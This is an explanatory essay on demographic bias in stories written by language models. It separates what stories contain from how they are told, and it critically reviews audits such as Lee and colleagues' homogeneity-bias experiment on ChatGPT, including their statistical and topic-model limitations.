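# Demographic bias in how language models tell stories, not only in what the stories say

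## What counts as content and what counts as manner in a generated story

Researchers examine stories written by large language models for demographic bias, meaning systematic differences in how a model portrays people according to their gender, ethnicity, nationality or religion. Most of their findings concern what the stories contain, such as which heroes are pretty and which are brave. A smaller body of research concerns how the stories are told, such as whether models use a different tone or point of view for some groups, or tell some groups' stories more uniformly than others'. Judging these claims requires knowing what counts as part of the telling, and researchers disagree about that.

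### How a bias audit works

The usual method is a matched-prompt audit. The researcher writes versions of a story request that differ only in a group label, a name or a pronoun. Each version is run many times, because the model's output is partly random and even identical prompts produce different stories. If a feature appears consistently more often in the stories from one version, the changed word is the likely cause.

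In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) audited bedtime stories in this way. One of their simplest prompts read "I am a father. Write a bedtime story for my son." Other versions used "mother" or "parent" and "daughter" or "child", and longer ones added the parent's nationality, ethnicity or religion. Three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral) answered each prompt five times, which gave 5,531 stories. Two annotators read 1,000 of them and listed each protagonist's attributes, and GPT-4o did the same for the rest.

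Appearance-related attributes were 55.26% more frequent in stories for girls than in stories for boys. The words most strongly associated with girls included "hair" and "gentle", while those for boys included "adventurous" and "brave". The prompts named the child who would hear the story, so the figure strictly describes stories written *for* girls, although the paper's abstract refers to girl protagonists. Physical attributes made up only about an eighth of all attributes in the collection, so a large relative increase may amount to rather few words per story.

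This is still a clear finding about content, because whether a heroine has curly hair is a fact about her, however the narrator words it. Setting is also content. When the prompt gave the parent's ethnicity as Middle Eastern, 76.3% of the stories took place in a desert.

Rooein and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess what the prompt had specified, using only the words of the story. It guessed the ethnicity correctly 85.2% of the time, against 16.7% for always naming the most common group, and the child's gender 57.7% of the time, against 33.4% for the same baseline. So the stories carry traces of the prompt. But the classifier used word frequencies, which count a word like "dragon" the same way as an adverb, so its success doesn't show whether the groups' stories differ in what happens or in how the model tells it.

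### Events and their telling

Narratologists, who study narrative structure, have long distinguished content from manner. Chatman (1978), in *Story and Discourse*, called them the "what" and the "way" of a narrative. The what, or story, consists of events, characters and settings. The way, or discourse, is the means by which the story reaches an audience. His main argument for the distinction is that stories can change medium. People can recognise "Sleeping Beauty" as a film, a ballet or a mime show, so something must stay the same in all of them. For Chatman, the chief features of discourse are order and selection. A narrator may rearrange events and may leave out most of them, as most stories leave out the hero's birth.

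Puckett, in *Narrative Theory*, illustrates order with a failed marriage that has a hopeful beginning (A), a rocky middle (B) and an end (C). A narrator can tell it in sequence (ABC), start among the quarrels and then go back (BAC), or open with the breakup (CAB). Each order gives the reader a different sense of the same marriage. Puckett's other example is Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial incident, two glimpses of a young man in a funny hat, in ninety-nine ways.

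For an audit, "the way" is too coarse a category, because a model could show bias in one part of it and none in another. It helps to separate five layers:

- wording and syntax, the choice of words and the build of sentences;
- tone, the feeling or attitude that the wording conveys;
- framing, the light in which the telling puts an event, and above all how much agency it gives a character, that is, how far the character acts, decides and changes events instead of merely undergoing them;
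- focalization, or whose perceptions and thoughts the reader receives;
- order and structure, including pace.

Here is a small invented event, told twice.

> When the storm blew out the harbour lamp, Ines took the matches, climbed the ninety steps and lit it again. An hour later her uncle steered his boat in past the rocks.

> Her uncle's boat was in, safe past the rocks, and Ines was trembling still. The dark had frightened her so, and the ninety steps had seemed to go on for ever, but the poor cold lamp had taken the flame at last.

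| Layer | First telling | Second telling |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and syntax | Plain verbs, one action to a clause | Longer sentences, emphatic words ("so", "for ever") |
| Tone | Brisk | Anxious, then tender |
| Framing and agency | Ines takes, climbs and lights | The dark frightens Ines; the lamp takes the flame |
| Focalization | Outward behaviour only | Ines's fear, and the stairs as they felt to her |
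| Order and structure | Order of occurrence | Starts from the end and goes back |

Focalization is the least familiar of these. The French theorist Gérard Genette coined the term in 1972 to replace "point of view", which he thought too visual and metaphorical. He also argued that earlier critics had confused who sees with who speaks. Alam, Rahman and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *FocalLens*, in which a third-person narrator reports that Samantha looked at a broken vase and felt a wave of guilt. The narrator speaks, but the perception and the guilt are Samantha's. Genette distinguished three types of focalization by comparing what the narrator tells with what the characters know. With zero focalization, the narrator tells more than any character knows, as in the traditional novel with an all-knowing narrator. With internal focalization, the narrator tells only what one character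 knows. With external focalization, the narrator tells less than the character knows, so the reader sees behaviour and must guess the thoughts and feelings behind it.

Point of view is hard to count. In the handbook entry *Focalization*, Burkhard Niederhoff notes that a sentence reporting that Mary sees John need not present the scene from Mary's point of view. That depends on the context and on how the narrator reports her seeing. A tally of words like "saw" and "noticed" would therefore not reliably show whose point of view a scene takes. The four literary scholars whom Alam and colleagues interviewed while designing their software all said that whether a passage is internal or external depends on the reader's interpretation.

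The example above also doesn't fully separate content from manner. Ines trembles only in the second telling. Perhaps she trembled both times and the first narrator left it out, which would make the difference one of selection, and so of manner. Or perhaps the two texts are about slightly different girls, one calm and one frightened, and the difference is one of content. A reader could check a news report against the real events, but Ines is fictional, so there is nothing outside the text to check. Chatman accepted that in practice the story is whatever a reader infers from the telling. The problem is acute for generated stories because an ordinary audit lets the model invent new events every time, so two stories from such an audit nearly always differ in both content and manner.

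### A happy ending and a rescued heroine

Most happy endings are happy because of what happens in them, but software that scores how positive a text is will register that happiness as tone. If a model writes stories in which one group's boats come home and the other's sink, it has given the groups different events, though the prose may be equally warm in both. A difference in tone is a difference in warmth between two tellings of the same return. A narrator can also make an ending happy by stopping early. Puckett's marriage ends happily if the narrator stops after A. The events have not changed, so the happiness comes from selection, which is part of the telling. A positivity score for a whole story cannot distinguish these cases, so on its own it is weak evidence about tone.

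Suppose a girl falls down a well and a boy pulls her out. On Chatman's account, a fair rough test of content is whether a ballet or a silent film could also convey it. Either could show the boy rescuing the girl, so her role as the rescued heroine is content. But a story can report the same rescue as "he saved her" or as "she clung to the rope until he had hauled her up." The two versions differ in framing, because the second gives her a much more active part.

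Researchers often use labels that cover both content and manner. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026), an eight-language follow-up to *Biased Tales*, summarizes earlier work on GPT-3's stories as finding that female characters appeared more often in domestic settings and passive roles. A domestic setting, such as a kitchen, is content, but a passive role might be a matter of what the woman does, how the narrator describes it, or both.

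*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent audit of bedtime stories, runs into the same difficulty. The researchers asked 16 models for short stories addressed to a daughter or a son, varying the country (35 in all) and the kind of storyteller (12). They repeated each combination five times and kept 62,873 stories. They counted words from two published dictionaries, one for agency and one for communion, a psychologists' term for warmth and connection to others. Stories for sons had more agency words than stories for daughters (34.88 per thousand compared with 32.14) and fewer communion words (46.00 compared with 49.33). After adjusting for differences between models, countries and storytellers, the researchers found 8.5% more agency language and 6.7% less communion language in stories for sons.

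Muthukumarana and colleagues call this a difference in "narrative framing", and it may be one. But if stories for sons have more dragon fights, the fights themselves would raise the count of agency words, just as a bolder telling of the same errand would. The dictionaries also cover the whole text, so words about a brave aunt count as much as words about the hero. The researchers are fairly careful on this point and describe the counts as shifts in the language of the stories. They also had three people compare 50 matched pairs of stories, and the word counts matched those readers' judgments better on some dimensions than on others. The result is solid evidence that the models write differently for sons and daughters, but it does not show how much of the difference is manner.

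### Where different authors draw the line

These boundaries are soft, so papers use the same words for different things. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) first raised the claim about uniform telling, based on an experiment with ChatGPT, in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*. They wrote that the bias affects "the manner in which the narratives are conveyed". By this they seem to mean whatever makes two texts alike beyond a shared topic, such as similar syntax or similar meaning, though similar meaning is at least partly content. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, use "structural" for something else, the recurrence of one plot across stories, and argue that this is a form of bias distinct from the familiar misrepresentation of groups.

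In Chatman's theory, a plot has form even before anyone tells it. He borrowed a second distinction from linguistics, between form and substance, and combined it with the first. The substance of a story's content is the world of possible people and actions that an author can draw on. The form of its content is the particular events and characters, and how they connect. Chatman was interested in verbal style only where it revealed something about the larger movement of the narrative, and otherwise treated it as a property of the medium, like brushwork. So a claim about form in Chatman's sense and a claim about phrasing can both sound like claims about "how the story is told" but have almost nothing in common.

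Computational researchers add their own groupings. In *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) put structure, style and medium together under discourse and treat the act of narrating as a further level. They concede that the levels often overlap and that most of the systems they surveyed span more than one. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) rate texts for "agency" on five scales: focalization, emotion, cognition, change of state and conflict. Genette would have counted focalization as part of the telling, but a conflict between two characters is clearly an event. A gap in agency scores between two groups would therefore not show whether the bias was in content or manner, though the score could be useful for other purposes.

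It seems most workable to count a story's events as content, including familiar plots, and the order and pace in which the text presents them as manner. For example, if a model's heroes always return home to their village, that is a pattern in content, while always opening with the homecoming and then going back to earlier events is a pattern in manner. Bias in plot is still worth measuring, but separately from bias in manner.

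### Average differences and differences in variety

Readers can also confuse a gap in averages with a gap in variation. Suppose an auditor scores every story for warmth on a scale from 0 to 10. If stories about women average 7 and stories about men average 5, the gap is in the averages. Now suppose instead that every story about a woman scores 5, while half the stories about men score 2 and the other half score 8. Both groups average 5, so comparing the averages would show no difference, even though warmth varies only in the stories about men. Social scientists call this second pattern homogeneity bias, a tendency to portray the members of one group as more alike than the members of another.

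A gap in averages can occur without a gap in variety, and vice versa, in either content or manner. Heroines might have curly hair more often than heroes do (content, average), or nearly all have the same job while heroes have many (content, variety). A narrator might use a gentler tone for girls (manner, average), or one tone for every girl and a range of tones for boys (manner, variety). Evidence for one of these gaps in manner is not evidence for the other.

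To measure variety across whole texts, researchers generally turn each story into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar texts get similar numbers. They then compare stories two at a time by cosine similarity, a score of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction. A group with *n* stories has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the average score over those pairs measures the group's sameness:

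sameness of group G = average of cos(*eᵢ*, *eⱼ*) over all pairs of stories *i*, *j* in G

Homogeneity bias against group A relative to group B then means that A's stories have the higher score.

*Biased Tales* contains both kinds of measurement. Rooein and colleagues found an average similarity of 51.6% between stories written for the same kind of family, with minimal differences between groups on every factor except nationality. The nationality gap reached 17%, with the most varied stories for Italians and the least varied for Sri Lankans, and the pattern held in all three models. For gender, the stories show a marked average difference in references to appearance but hardly any difference in variety. The similarity score, like the classifier, reflects both content and manner, so either could explain the gap between stories for Italians and Sri Lankans.

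Homogeneity bias also differs from general homogenisation, which is sameness across all of a model's stories, whichever group they are about. In the formula, general homogenisation means high scores for every group, while homogeneity bias means a gap between the groups' scores. Rettberg and Wigers found the same basic plot for country after country, which is general homogenisation. That finding alone doesn't suggest that one country's stories resemble each other more than another's do. If anything, extreme general homogenisation would leave little room for a gap, because the stories for every group would already be nearly identical.

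### The psychology of seeing a group as all alike

The expectation that models would portray some groups with less variety comes from research on people. Lee and colleagues recount that social psychologists, including Linville and Jones (1980), first found that people tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Later studies found this effect across gender, age, race, political orientation and college major.

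If people saw outsiders as more alike only because they were outsiders, the effect would have little bearing on a language model, which has no group of its own. But later work by Fiske, by Guinote and colleagues, and by others found that while members of dominant groups did see outsiders as more alike, members of subordinate groups tended to see their *own* group as more uniform. Status and power therefore seemed to explain the pattern better than membership did, since people generally saw subordinate groups as more alike, whichever group they belonged to themselves. This predicts that a model trained on human writing will tell less varied stories about women than about men, and about ethnic minorities than about the majority. However, Guinote, Judd and Brauer (2002) reported that more powerful groups actually are more variable, so some of what people perceive may be accurate.

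Brauer and Er-rafiy (2011) found that leading people to see a group as more varied reduced prejudice and discrimination against it, and they followed this up in 2013 with four laboratory and field experiments. Lee and colleagues base much of their case for concern on this work. These findings could plausibly extend to generated fiction, but that is an extrapolation. The experiments changed how varied a group looked to people, and someone reading a chatbot's stories usually sees only one or two, not the five hundred that an auditor compares.

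## The experiment that first raised the claim

Lee and colleagues ran their ChatGPT experiment on gpt-3.5-turbo as it stood on 25 July 2023. They presented it in June 2024 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The experiment measured how similar the texts about each group were to one another. The claim about how the model tells stories came from follow-up analyses in the paper's supplement and is much less secure than the main finding.

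### What ChatGPT had to write

Each prompt asked for a 30-word text about an African, Asian, Hispanic or White American man or woman. A typical prompt was "Write a 30-word story about an Asian American woman." Other prompts asked for one of twelve other formats instead of a story. Seven were more or less stories (a narrative, a synopsis, and tragic, funny, romantic, horror and dramatic stories). The other five were closer to descriptions (a biography, a character description, an introduction, a self-introduction and a social media profile). The headline figures pool all 13 formats, so they cover these descriptions as well as stories.

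The researchers combined eight groups with 13 formats to make 104 prompts. They collected 500 texts for each prompt, or 52,000 in all, because samples of 10 or 100 had given less stable results in pilot tests. They set a length limit so that varying lengths would not distort the comparison, but ChatGPT followed it loosely and wrote 26.61 words on average. ChatGPT also refused 50 requests, 33 of them for horror stories, and the researchers collected replacements.

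The researchers had registered three questions in advance, none of them about how the stories were narrated. They asked whether ChatGPT would portray the three minority groups as more homogeneous than White Americans, whether it would portray women as more homogeneous than men, and whether the gender gap would be the same in every racial group.

### From texts to similarity scores

To compare the texts, Lee and colleagues turned each one into a sentence embedding with BERT, an older language model that analyses text instead of writing it. BERT processes text in layers, each of which produces its own embedding, and the researchers used the one from the second-to-last layer. Later layers reflect more context, but the last is thought to be too closely tied to the guessing tasks BERT was trained on.

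The cosine similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v* is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Here *u* · *v* means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. The length |*u*| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in *u*. A BERT embedding of this kind has 768 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model writes three tiny stories about firefighters, and an encoder (the program that produces the embeddings) gives them these values:

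| Text | Embedding |
|---|---|
| 1. She braved the flames and inspired her town. | (4, 3) |
| 2. She faced the fire and gave her town hope. | (3, 4) |
| 3. She burned the toast at the station again. | (5, 0) |

Each embedding has length 5. Texts 1 and 2 score (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, texts 1 and 3 score 20/25 = 0.80, and texts 2 and 3 score 15/25 = 0.60. The three pairs average about 0.79. If three stories about plumbers averaged 0.70, then by this measure the model would have portrayed firefighters as more homogeneous than plumbers.

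The 500 texts for each prompt form 124,750 pairs (500 × 499 / 2), which makes nearly 13 million pairs across 104 prompts. The researchers compared only texts that answered the same prompt, so they never paired a horror story with a biography. Raw BERT scores bunch near the top of the scale. Ten random pairs of stories about a White American man, printed in the supplement, all scored between 0.81 and 0.91. To make the differences easier to read, the researchers subtracted the overall average from every score and divided by the standard deviation. The results are therefore in standard deviations, and a positive gap means that a group's texts are more alike.

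They then fitted a linear mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that here gives each text format its own baseline:

score of a pair = constant + race + gender + (race × gender) + format + remainder

The format term accounts for the fact that two self-introductions are likely to resemble each other more than two stories do, whoever they are about. The race × gender term allows the gap between women and men to differ across racial groups. The headline gaps come from simpler models that include only race or only gender.

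### More alike, by a modest amount

Texts about each of the three minority groups were more alike than texts about White Americans. The gap was 0.33 standard deviations for African Americans, 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. These differences are real but modest. If similarity scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans in the same format about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

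The gender gap was far smaller. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by 0.037 standard deviations, which gives about 51% by the same calculation. Most of this average gap came from Hispanic Americans, among whom women scored 0.12 above men. The gap was about 0.01 for both African and Asian Americans and practically zero for White Americans. An abstract from an earlier workshop version, *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations*, is more direct than the final paper, describing the gender effect as "consistent and substantively meaningful only among Hispanic Americans."

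The similarity score depends on the encoder, so Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with six other settings: another layer of BERT, two layers of a related model, RoBERTa, and three Sentence-BERT models, which are trained specifically to compare sentences. They also repeated the original analysis after deleting the words for race and gender, since a phrase like "African American" in every text could by itself raise the similarity score.

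| Encoder setting | African American | Asian American | Hispanic American | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, second-to-last layer (registered) | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.037 |
| BERT, third-to-last layer | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.049 |
| RoBERTa, second-to-last layer | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| RoBERTa, third-to-last layer | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.087 |
| Sentence-BERT (all-mpnet-base-v2) | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.090 |
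| Sentence-BERT (all-distilroberta-v1) | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.069 |
| Sentence-BERT (all-MiniLM-L12-v2) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.036 |
| Registered setting, identity words removed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.073 |

*Gaps in standard deviations. The racial gaps are relative to White Americans.*

All the racial gaps are positive, and the registered setting gives some of the smallest. The overall gender gap is also positive throughout, but it is less stable within racial groups. For both Asian and White Americans, the gap reversed under two of the three Sentence-BERT models, with texts about men more uniform than texts about women. Lee and colleagues concluded that the gender effect was consistent only for African and Hispanic Americans.

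The pair scores for Hispanic Americans were much more spread out than for any other group, with standard deviations of 1.34 for men and 1.25 for women, against 0.79 to 0.95 elsewhere. ChatGPT seems to have written some of these texts partly or wholly in Spanish, because when the researchers later sorted all the texts by topic, the leading words of one topic were "hola", "mujer", "soy", "cultura" and "latina". An encoder trained on English would probably give a Spanish text and an English one a low similarity score, which would widen the spread and lower the group's average. The true gap for Hispanic Americans could then be larger than 0.18. And if ChatGPT used Spanish more often for one gender than the other, some of the gender gap in this group could come from the difference in language.

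Lee and colleagues could only speculate about causes, since OpenAI did not disclose the training data. They suggest that a model may write more varied texts about groups that appear more often in its training data, because it has more examples of them. Alternatively, texts in the data may describe some groups through the same few stereotypes, which would narrow what the model writes about them. They propose testing the first explanation by training two models that differ only in whether their training data is balanced by race or gender.

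Lee and colleagues also raise an objection to their own prompts. Americans seldom call someone "a White American man" unless race is the subject, so the phrase could steer a model towards an unusually narrow set of texts. The printed examples support this, since many are about a White man confronting his privilege or learning to embrace diversity. They argue that the prompts may therefore have understated the gap, because an ordinary story about a White man would not have this theme. That seems plausible, but it isn't obvious that a prompt that leaves race out would produce more variety.

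### How certain the gaps are

The paper reports very large test statistics, such as a *t* of 508.81 for African Americans compared with White Americans, when anything above about 2 usually counts as significant. But the mixed-effects model treats every pair of texts as independent evidence, even though the pairs overlap. In the firefighter example, the burnt toast story is in two of the three pairs, so a more typical story in its place would have raised both scores. In the actual data, each prompt's 124,750 pairs come from only 500 independent texts. Each text is in 499 pairs, so one unusual text lowers 499 scores.

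Political scientists face the same problem when they study pairs of countries, because a new leader in one country can change its relations with all the others. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, simulated data sets with 20 to 150 members. Methods that ignored the overlap between pairs grossly understated the uncertainty. The researchers proposed a corrected formula that adds the correlation between any two pairs that share a member, and it was quite reliable once there were 50 to 100 members. Evaluations of language models have begun to use this correction. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), for instance, applies it to pairs of jokes, where the same joke can appear in more than one pair.

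Lee and colleagues did not make this correction, but it is possible to work out how much it could matter. If *n* independent texts supply all the pairs for a prompt, the true standard error of their average score can be at most √(*n* − 1) times the one that ignores the overlap. For 500 texts that is about 22. Dividing the published statistics by 22 therefore gives roughly the harshest possible reading:

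| Comparison | Published statistic | Divided by 22 |
|---|---|---|
| African and White Americans | 508.81 | 23 |
| Asian and White Americans | 478.74 | 22 |
| Hispanic and White Americans | 275.05 | 13 |
| Women and men, all groups | 78.68 | 3.6 |
| Women and men, Hispanic Americans | 133.86 | 6.1 |
| Women and men, Asian Americans | 14.54 | 0.7 |
| Women and men, African Americans | 10.79 | 0.5 |

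The racial gaps easily survive the correction. In the registered analysis, the gender gaps among Asian and African Americans might be due to chance alone, even with a correction half as large. Some of the other encoders gave much bigger gender gaps for African Americans, so the evidence for that group is slightly stronger than the table suggests.

The model also assumes that the gap between groups is the same size in all 13 text formats, though it gives each format its own baseline. Lee and colleagues said they did not expect the gap to vary. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (2013) argues instead that mixed-effects models generalise best when they allow for every such variation that the design justifies. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, a paper on eye movements, explains that leaving out real variation produces false positives,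 but including too much can cause a model to miss real effects.

If the gap varies by format, a conclusion about short texts in general rests on a sample of 13 formats, however many texts each contains. A few of those formats could easily account for an average gender gap of 0.037. The evidence for the racial gaps is stronger because they are several times larger. Lee and Jeon (2025) also found homogeneity bias again when they compared sentence similarity in six models in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*.

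### The problem of shared topics

Two stories about overcoming prejudice will probably score as more similar than a story about prejudice and a story about cooking, even if different people wrote the first two in quite different styles.

The researchers had in fact relied on this early on. In the first version of the paper, from January 2024, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations*, described a pilot study that was meant to check whether cosine similarity measured sameness at all. They had ChatGPT write 100 stories about men from each racial group, then marked by hand which stories were about overcoming hardship. Their published counts of pairs imply the following totals:

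| Men in the stories | Hardship stories out of 100 | Average raw similarity |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 97 | 0.898 |
| Asian American | 75 | 0.882 |
| Hispanic American | 62 | 0.887 |
| White American | 16 | 0.859 |

The reasoning was that if the score captured sameness, groups with more hardship stories should score higher, and broadly they did. This is reasonable support for the measure, but it also raises the possibility that the gap between groups mostly reflects how often ChatGPT writes about hardship. The January version contained no claim about how the stories were told. That claim appeared in the conference version, along with analyses intended to show that shared topics could not fully explain the gap.

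For these analyses, Lee and colleagues fitted a topic model, a statistical method that sorts texts into themes by the words that occur together. They removed the words that came from the prompts and chose 15 topics after trying 5, 10, 15 and 20. The model estimates how much of each text belongs to each topic, and the researchers assigned each text to its main topic. The two most common topics were both about hardship, with leading words such as "resilience", "adversity" and "barrier". One of them was the main topic of 41.86% of the texts about African Americans, 26.15% of those about Asian Americans, 18.65% of those about Hispanic Americans and 3.57% of those about White Americans.

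This difference could produce a gap in similarity without any difference in style. Suppose that any two hardship texts score 0.9 and every other pair scores 0.7. If a share *p* of a group's texts is about hardship, then about *p*² of the pairs consist of two hardship texts, and the group's average is

0.7 + 0.2*p*²

*p*² is about 0.175 for African Americans and 0.001 for White Americans, which gives averages of 0.735 and 0.700. An auditor who saw only these averages would find homogeneity bias, even though the group had made no difference to how ChatGPT wrote either hardship texts or other texts.

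The same sum also suggests that hardship does not explain the whole effect. It gives 0.714 for Asian Americans and 0.707 for Hispanic Americans, so the order of the groups matches the registered result. But the predicted gap for Asian Americans is less than half the one for African Americans, while the measured gaps were almost equal (0.31 and 0.33). The pilot also supports this, as the stories about Hispanic American men were slightly more alike than those about Asian American men despite containing less hardship. However, the values 0.9 and 0.7 are invented, and a different topic might remove the mismatch between the predicted and measured gaps.

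### Four attempts to rule topics out

Lee and colleagues first tried to exclude the theme of hardship by rerunning all 104 prompts with an added instruction: "Don't mention experiencing discrimination, hardship, or adversity." The texts about minority groups were still more alike than those about White Americans, by 0.15 standard deviations for African Americans, 0.16 for Asian Americans and 0.30 for Hispanic Americans. The original differences were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.18, but the two sets of figures can be compared only loosely, because each set of scores has its own standard deviation. The rerun also had only 100 texts per prompt, which the researchers had found too few for stable estimates in the main study. The smaller differences for African and Asian Americans are therefore only weak evidence that hardship accounted for about half the bias against them.

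It is also unclear how much hardship the instruction removed. The researchers searched the new texts about minority groups for the words "adversity" and "barrier", and the share containing either fell from 24.80% to 3.00%. But a text can be about hardship without using these words. One pilot story, which the researchers had marked as a hardship story, uses neither word but has an Asian American man "overcoming stereotypes with determination, resilience, and a humble spirit".

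In a stricter test, every prompt asked for a story about a chef preparing a special meal for a loved one, and only the chef's racial group and gender changed. The words "adversity" and "barrier" never appeared in the 600 stories about minority chefs. Stories about each of the three minority groups were again more uniform than those about White Americans. Lee and colleagues give only test statistics (34.22 for African Americans, 26.16 for Asian Americans and 68.93 for Hispanic Americans), but with 9,900 pairs per group these correspond to gaps of roughly 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0 standard deviations. The pairs share texts, and with 100 texts per prompt, correcting for that overlap could divide the statistics by as much as 10. All three would still be above 2, though not by much for Asian Americans.

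The next analysis returned to the original texts and compared only those about hardship. If the bias came entirely from how often ChatGPT chose this theme, it should disappear among texts that all share it. But in both hardship topics, the texts about each minority group were still more alike than the texts about White Americans. The groups were very unequal in size, with only about 464 texts about White Americans (3.57% of 13,000) and more than 5,400 about African Americans. The analysis also used simple *t*-tests that did not account for text format. Finally, texts with the same main topic can differ in how much they focus on it. A text about a White man that was half about adversity and half about travel could be grouped with one entirely about adversity.

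Finally, the researchers checked how widely each group's texts were spread over the 15 topics. They expected the texts about White Americans to be the most spread out, but found nearly the opposite.

| Share of texts in the group's most common topics | African American | Asian American | Hispanic American | White American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 24% | 15% | 16% | 22% |
| Top 2 | 42% | 29% | 27% | 36% |
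| Top 3 | 52% | 41% | 36% | 50% |
| Top 4 | 60% | 49% | 45% | 61% |
| Top 5 | 68% | 57% | 54% | 70% |

ChatGPT's texts about White Americans were concentrated in nearly as few topics as its texts about African Americans, though the topics were different. Assuming the remaining texts are spread evenly over the other ten topics, two random texts about White Americans have about a 12% chance of sharing a main topic, compared with 8% or 9% for Asian and Hispanic Americans. Yet the texts about Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than those about White Americans. This is probably the best evidence in the supplement that the number of shared topics does not explain the bias.

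Topic could still explain the result in another way. Some topics may be much more formulaic than others, as in the example above where hardship pairs scored 0.9. A group whose texts were spread over several formulaic topics could then score higher than a group whose texts were concentrated in a few less formulaic ones.

### What remains when topics are gone

From these results, Lee and colleagues argue by elimination. Texts about minority groups are more alike, and shared topics explain only part of this, so something else must explain the rest. That may be the aspects of meaning and syntax that sentence embeddings capture but a topic model misses. In the results section they write cautiously that the bias "may also be attributed to" such elements, but in the introduction they present the claim about how stories are told as a finding.

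The first steps are reasonably convincing. The checks have different weaknesses, but the gap persisted in every check, so 15 topics are unlikely to account for all of it.

The last step does not follow, because a topic model also misses some differences in content. With only 15 categories for 52,000 texts, it can put two texts under "hardship" even though a man opens a restaurant in one and wins a court case in the other. If most African American hardship texts were about breaking barriers at work, while the White American ones ranged from illness to bankruptcy to a failed climb of Everest, the African American texts would be more alike within the same topic, but the difference would be in events, and so in content.

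The chef stories have the same problem. Suppose ChatGPT had nearly every Hispanic American chef make tamales from a grandmother's recipe, while the White American chefs made roast chicken, risotto or pancakes. The stories about Hispanic American chefs would then score as more uniform, even if the narrator's style never changed. A prompt that mentions both ethnicity and cooking could plausibly produce stereotyped dishes, which might explain why the Hispanic American gap was the largest of the three. Stories could also become more uniform when the prompt forbids hardship, if ChatGPT writes about food, festivals and pride in heritage instead.

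Shared syntax may also contribute to the similarity. In the pair of stories about African American men with the highest similarity score, the sentences follow the same pattern almost word for word. Both stories begin "In a world divided by prejudice", both have a man who breaks stereotypes, and both end with him moving others to "rise above" something and "embrace unity". But they also describe the same events, and the score does not separate the effect of syntax from that of events. Lee and colleagues did not measure syntax, tone or point of view separately, so the experiment does not show that any of these was more uniform for one group than another.

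Ruling out other explanations also works only if all of them have been considered. The encoder itself could produce the result if it represents differences among texts about some groups less finely than differences among texts about others. Using seven settings does not protect against a flaw they share, and all seven come from closely related models. A follow-up that Lee submitted in July 2024, *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, suggests that the earlier bias may have come from the encoders instead of the language models.

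### How much manner fits into thirty words

These texts are too short to show much of how a story is told, even if content could be perfectly separated from manner. At about 27 words, most summarise a life or a change of heart in one or two sentences. A text that short has wording, syntax and some tone. It may also have framing, since "he shattered stereotypes" gives a character more agency than "stereotypes fell away around him" would. Point of view appears occasionally, as when a man in one story closes his eyes, "feeling the weight of history on his shoulders", which gives the reader his inner experience. But there is hardly room to shift between characters' perspectives, tell events out of order, or vary the pace between scenes. A social media profile, one of the 13 formats, may have no narrative at all.

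If the argument by elimination had succeeded, it would have supported a claim about phrasing and sentence form, but hardly one about narrative structure. Lee and colleagues started with short texts, partly because sentence embeddings suit them, and they acknowledge that ChatGPT's answers are rarely this short. They expect the bias to build up from sentence to sentence and to be at least as strong in longer texts. They may be right, since a longer story could repeat the same stock phrases and attitudes many times. But a longer story also gives the model more chances to introduce a detail that sets it apart from the next, and the experiment can't show which effect would be stronger. Lee's follow-up lists syntax and the choice of topics in longer texts as questions for future research.

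## Later tests on other models and other groups

The 2024 experiment tested only gpt-3.5-turbo, which is now long out of date. Researchers have since looked for homogeneity bias in other models, using other ways of indicating a person's group and other measures of similarity. The bias usually reappears when they compare whole texts by sentence embedding, but much less consistently with other measures. None of these tests separates how a story is told from what it says.

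### Six more models

Lee and Jeon's 2025 study repeats the comparison on six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. The models wrote about Black and White men and women in response to 200 prompt templates. The 2024 experiment used only 13 text formats, so the 2025 result is less likely to be due to a few odd prompts. Lee and Jeon compared the texts using an encoder trained specifically to judge sentence similarity.

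Five of the six models wrote more uniform texts about Black people than about White people, and five of the six wrote more uniform texts about women than about men. So the bias isn't limited to one version of ChatGPT. The count alone is fairly weak evidence, though, because six coin tosses produce at least five heads about 11% of the time, and models trained on much the same web text are less independent than coin tosses. The similarity score also still combines what the texts say with how they say it.

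Lee and Jeon mainly wanted to know where the bias comes from. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then drawing one. Perhaps the probability is concentrated on fewer tokens when models write about some groups, which would make the texts about those groups more alike.

To test this, Lee and Jeon looked at the 20 most likely tokens at each step and calculated two measures of uncertainty from their probabilities *pᵢ*:

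entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

probability of differentiation = 1 − Σ *pᵢ*²

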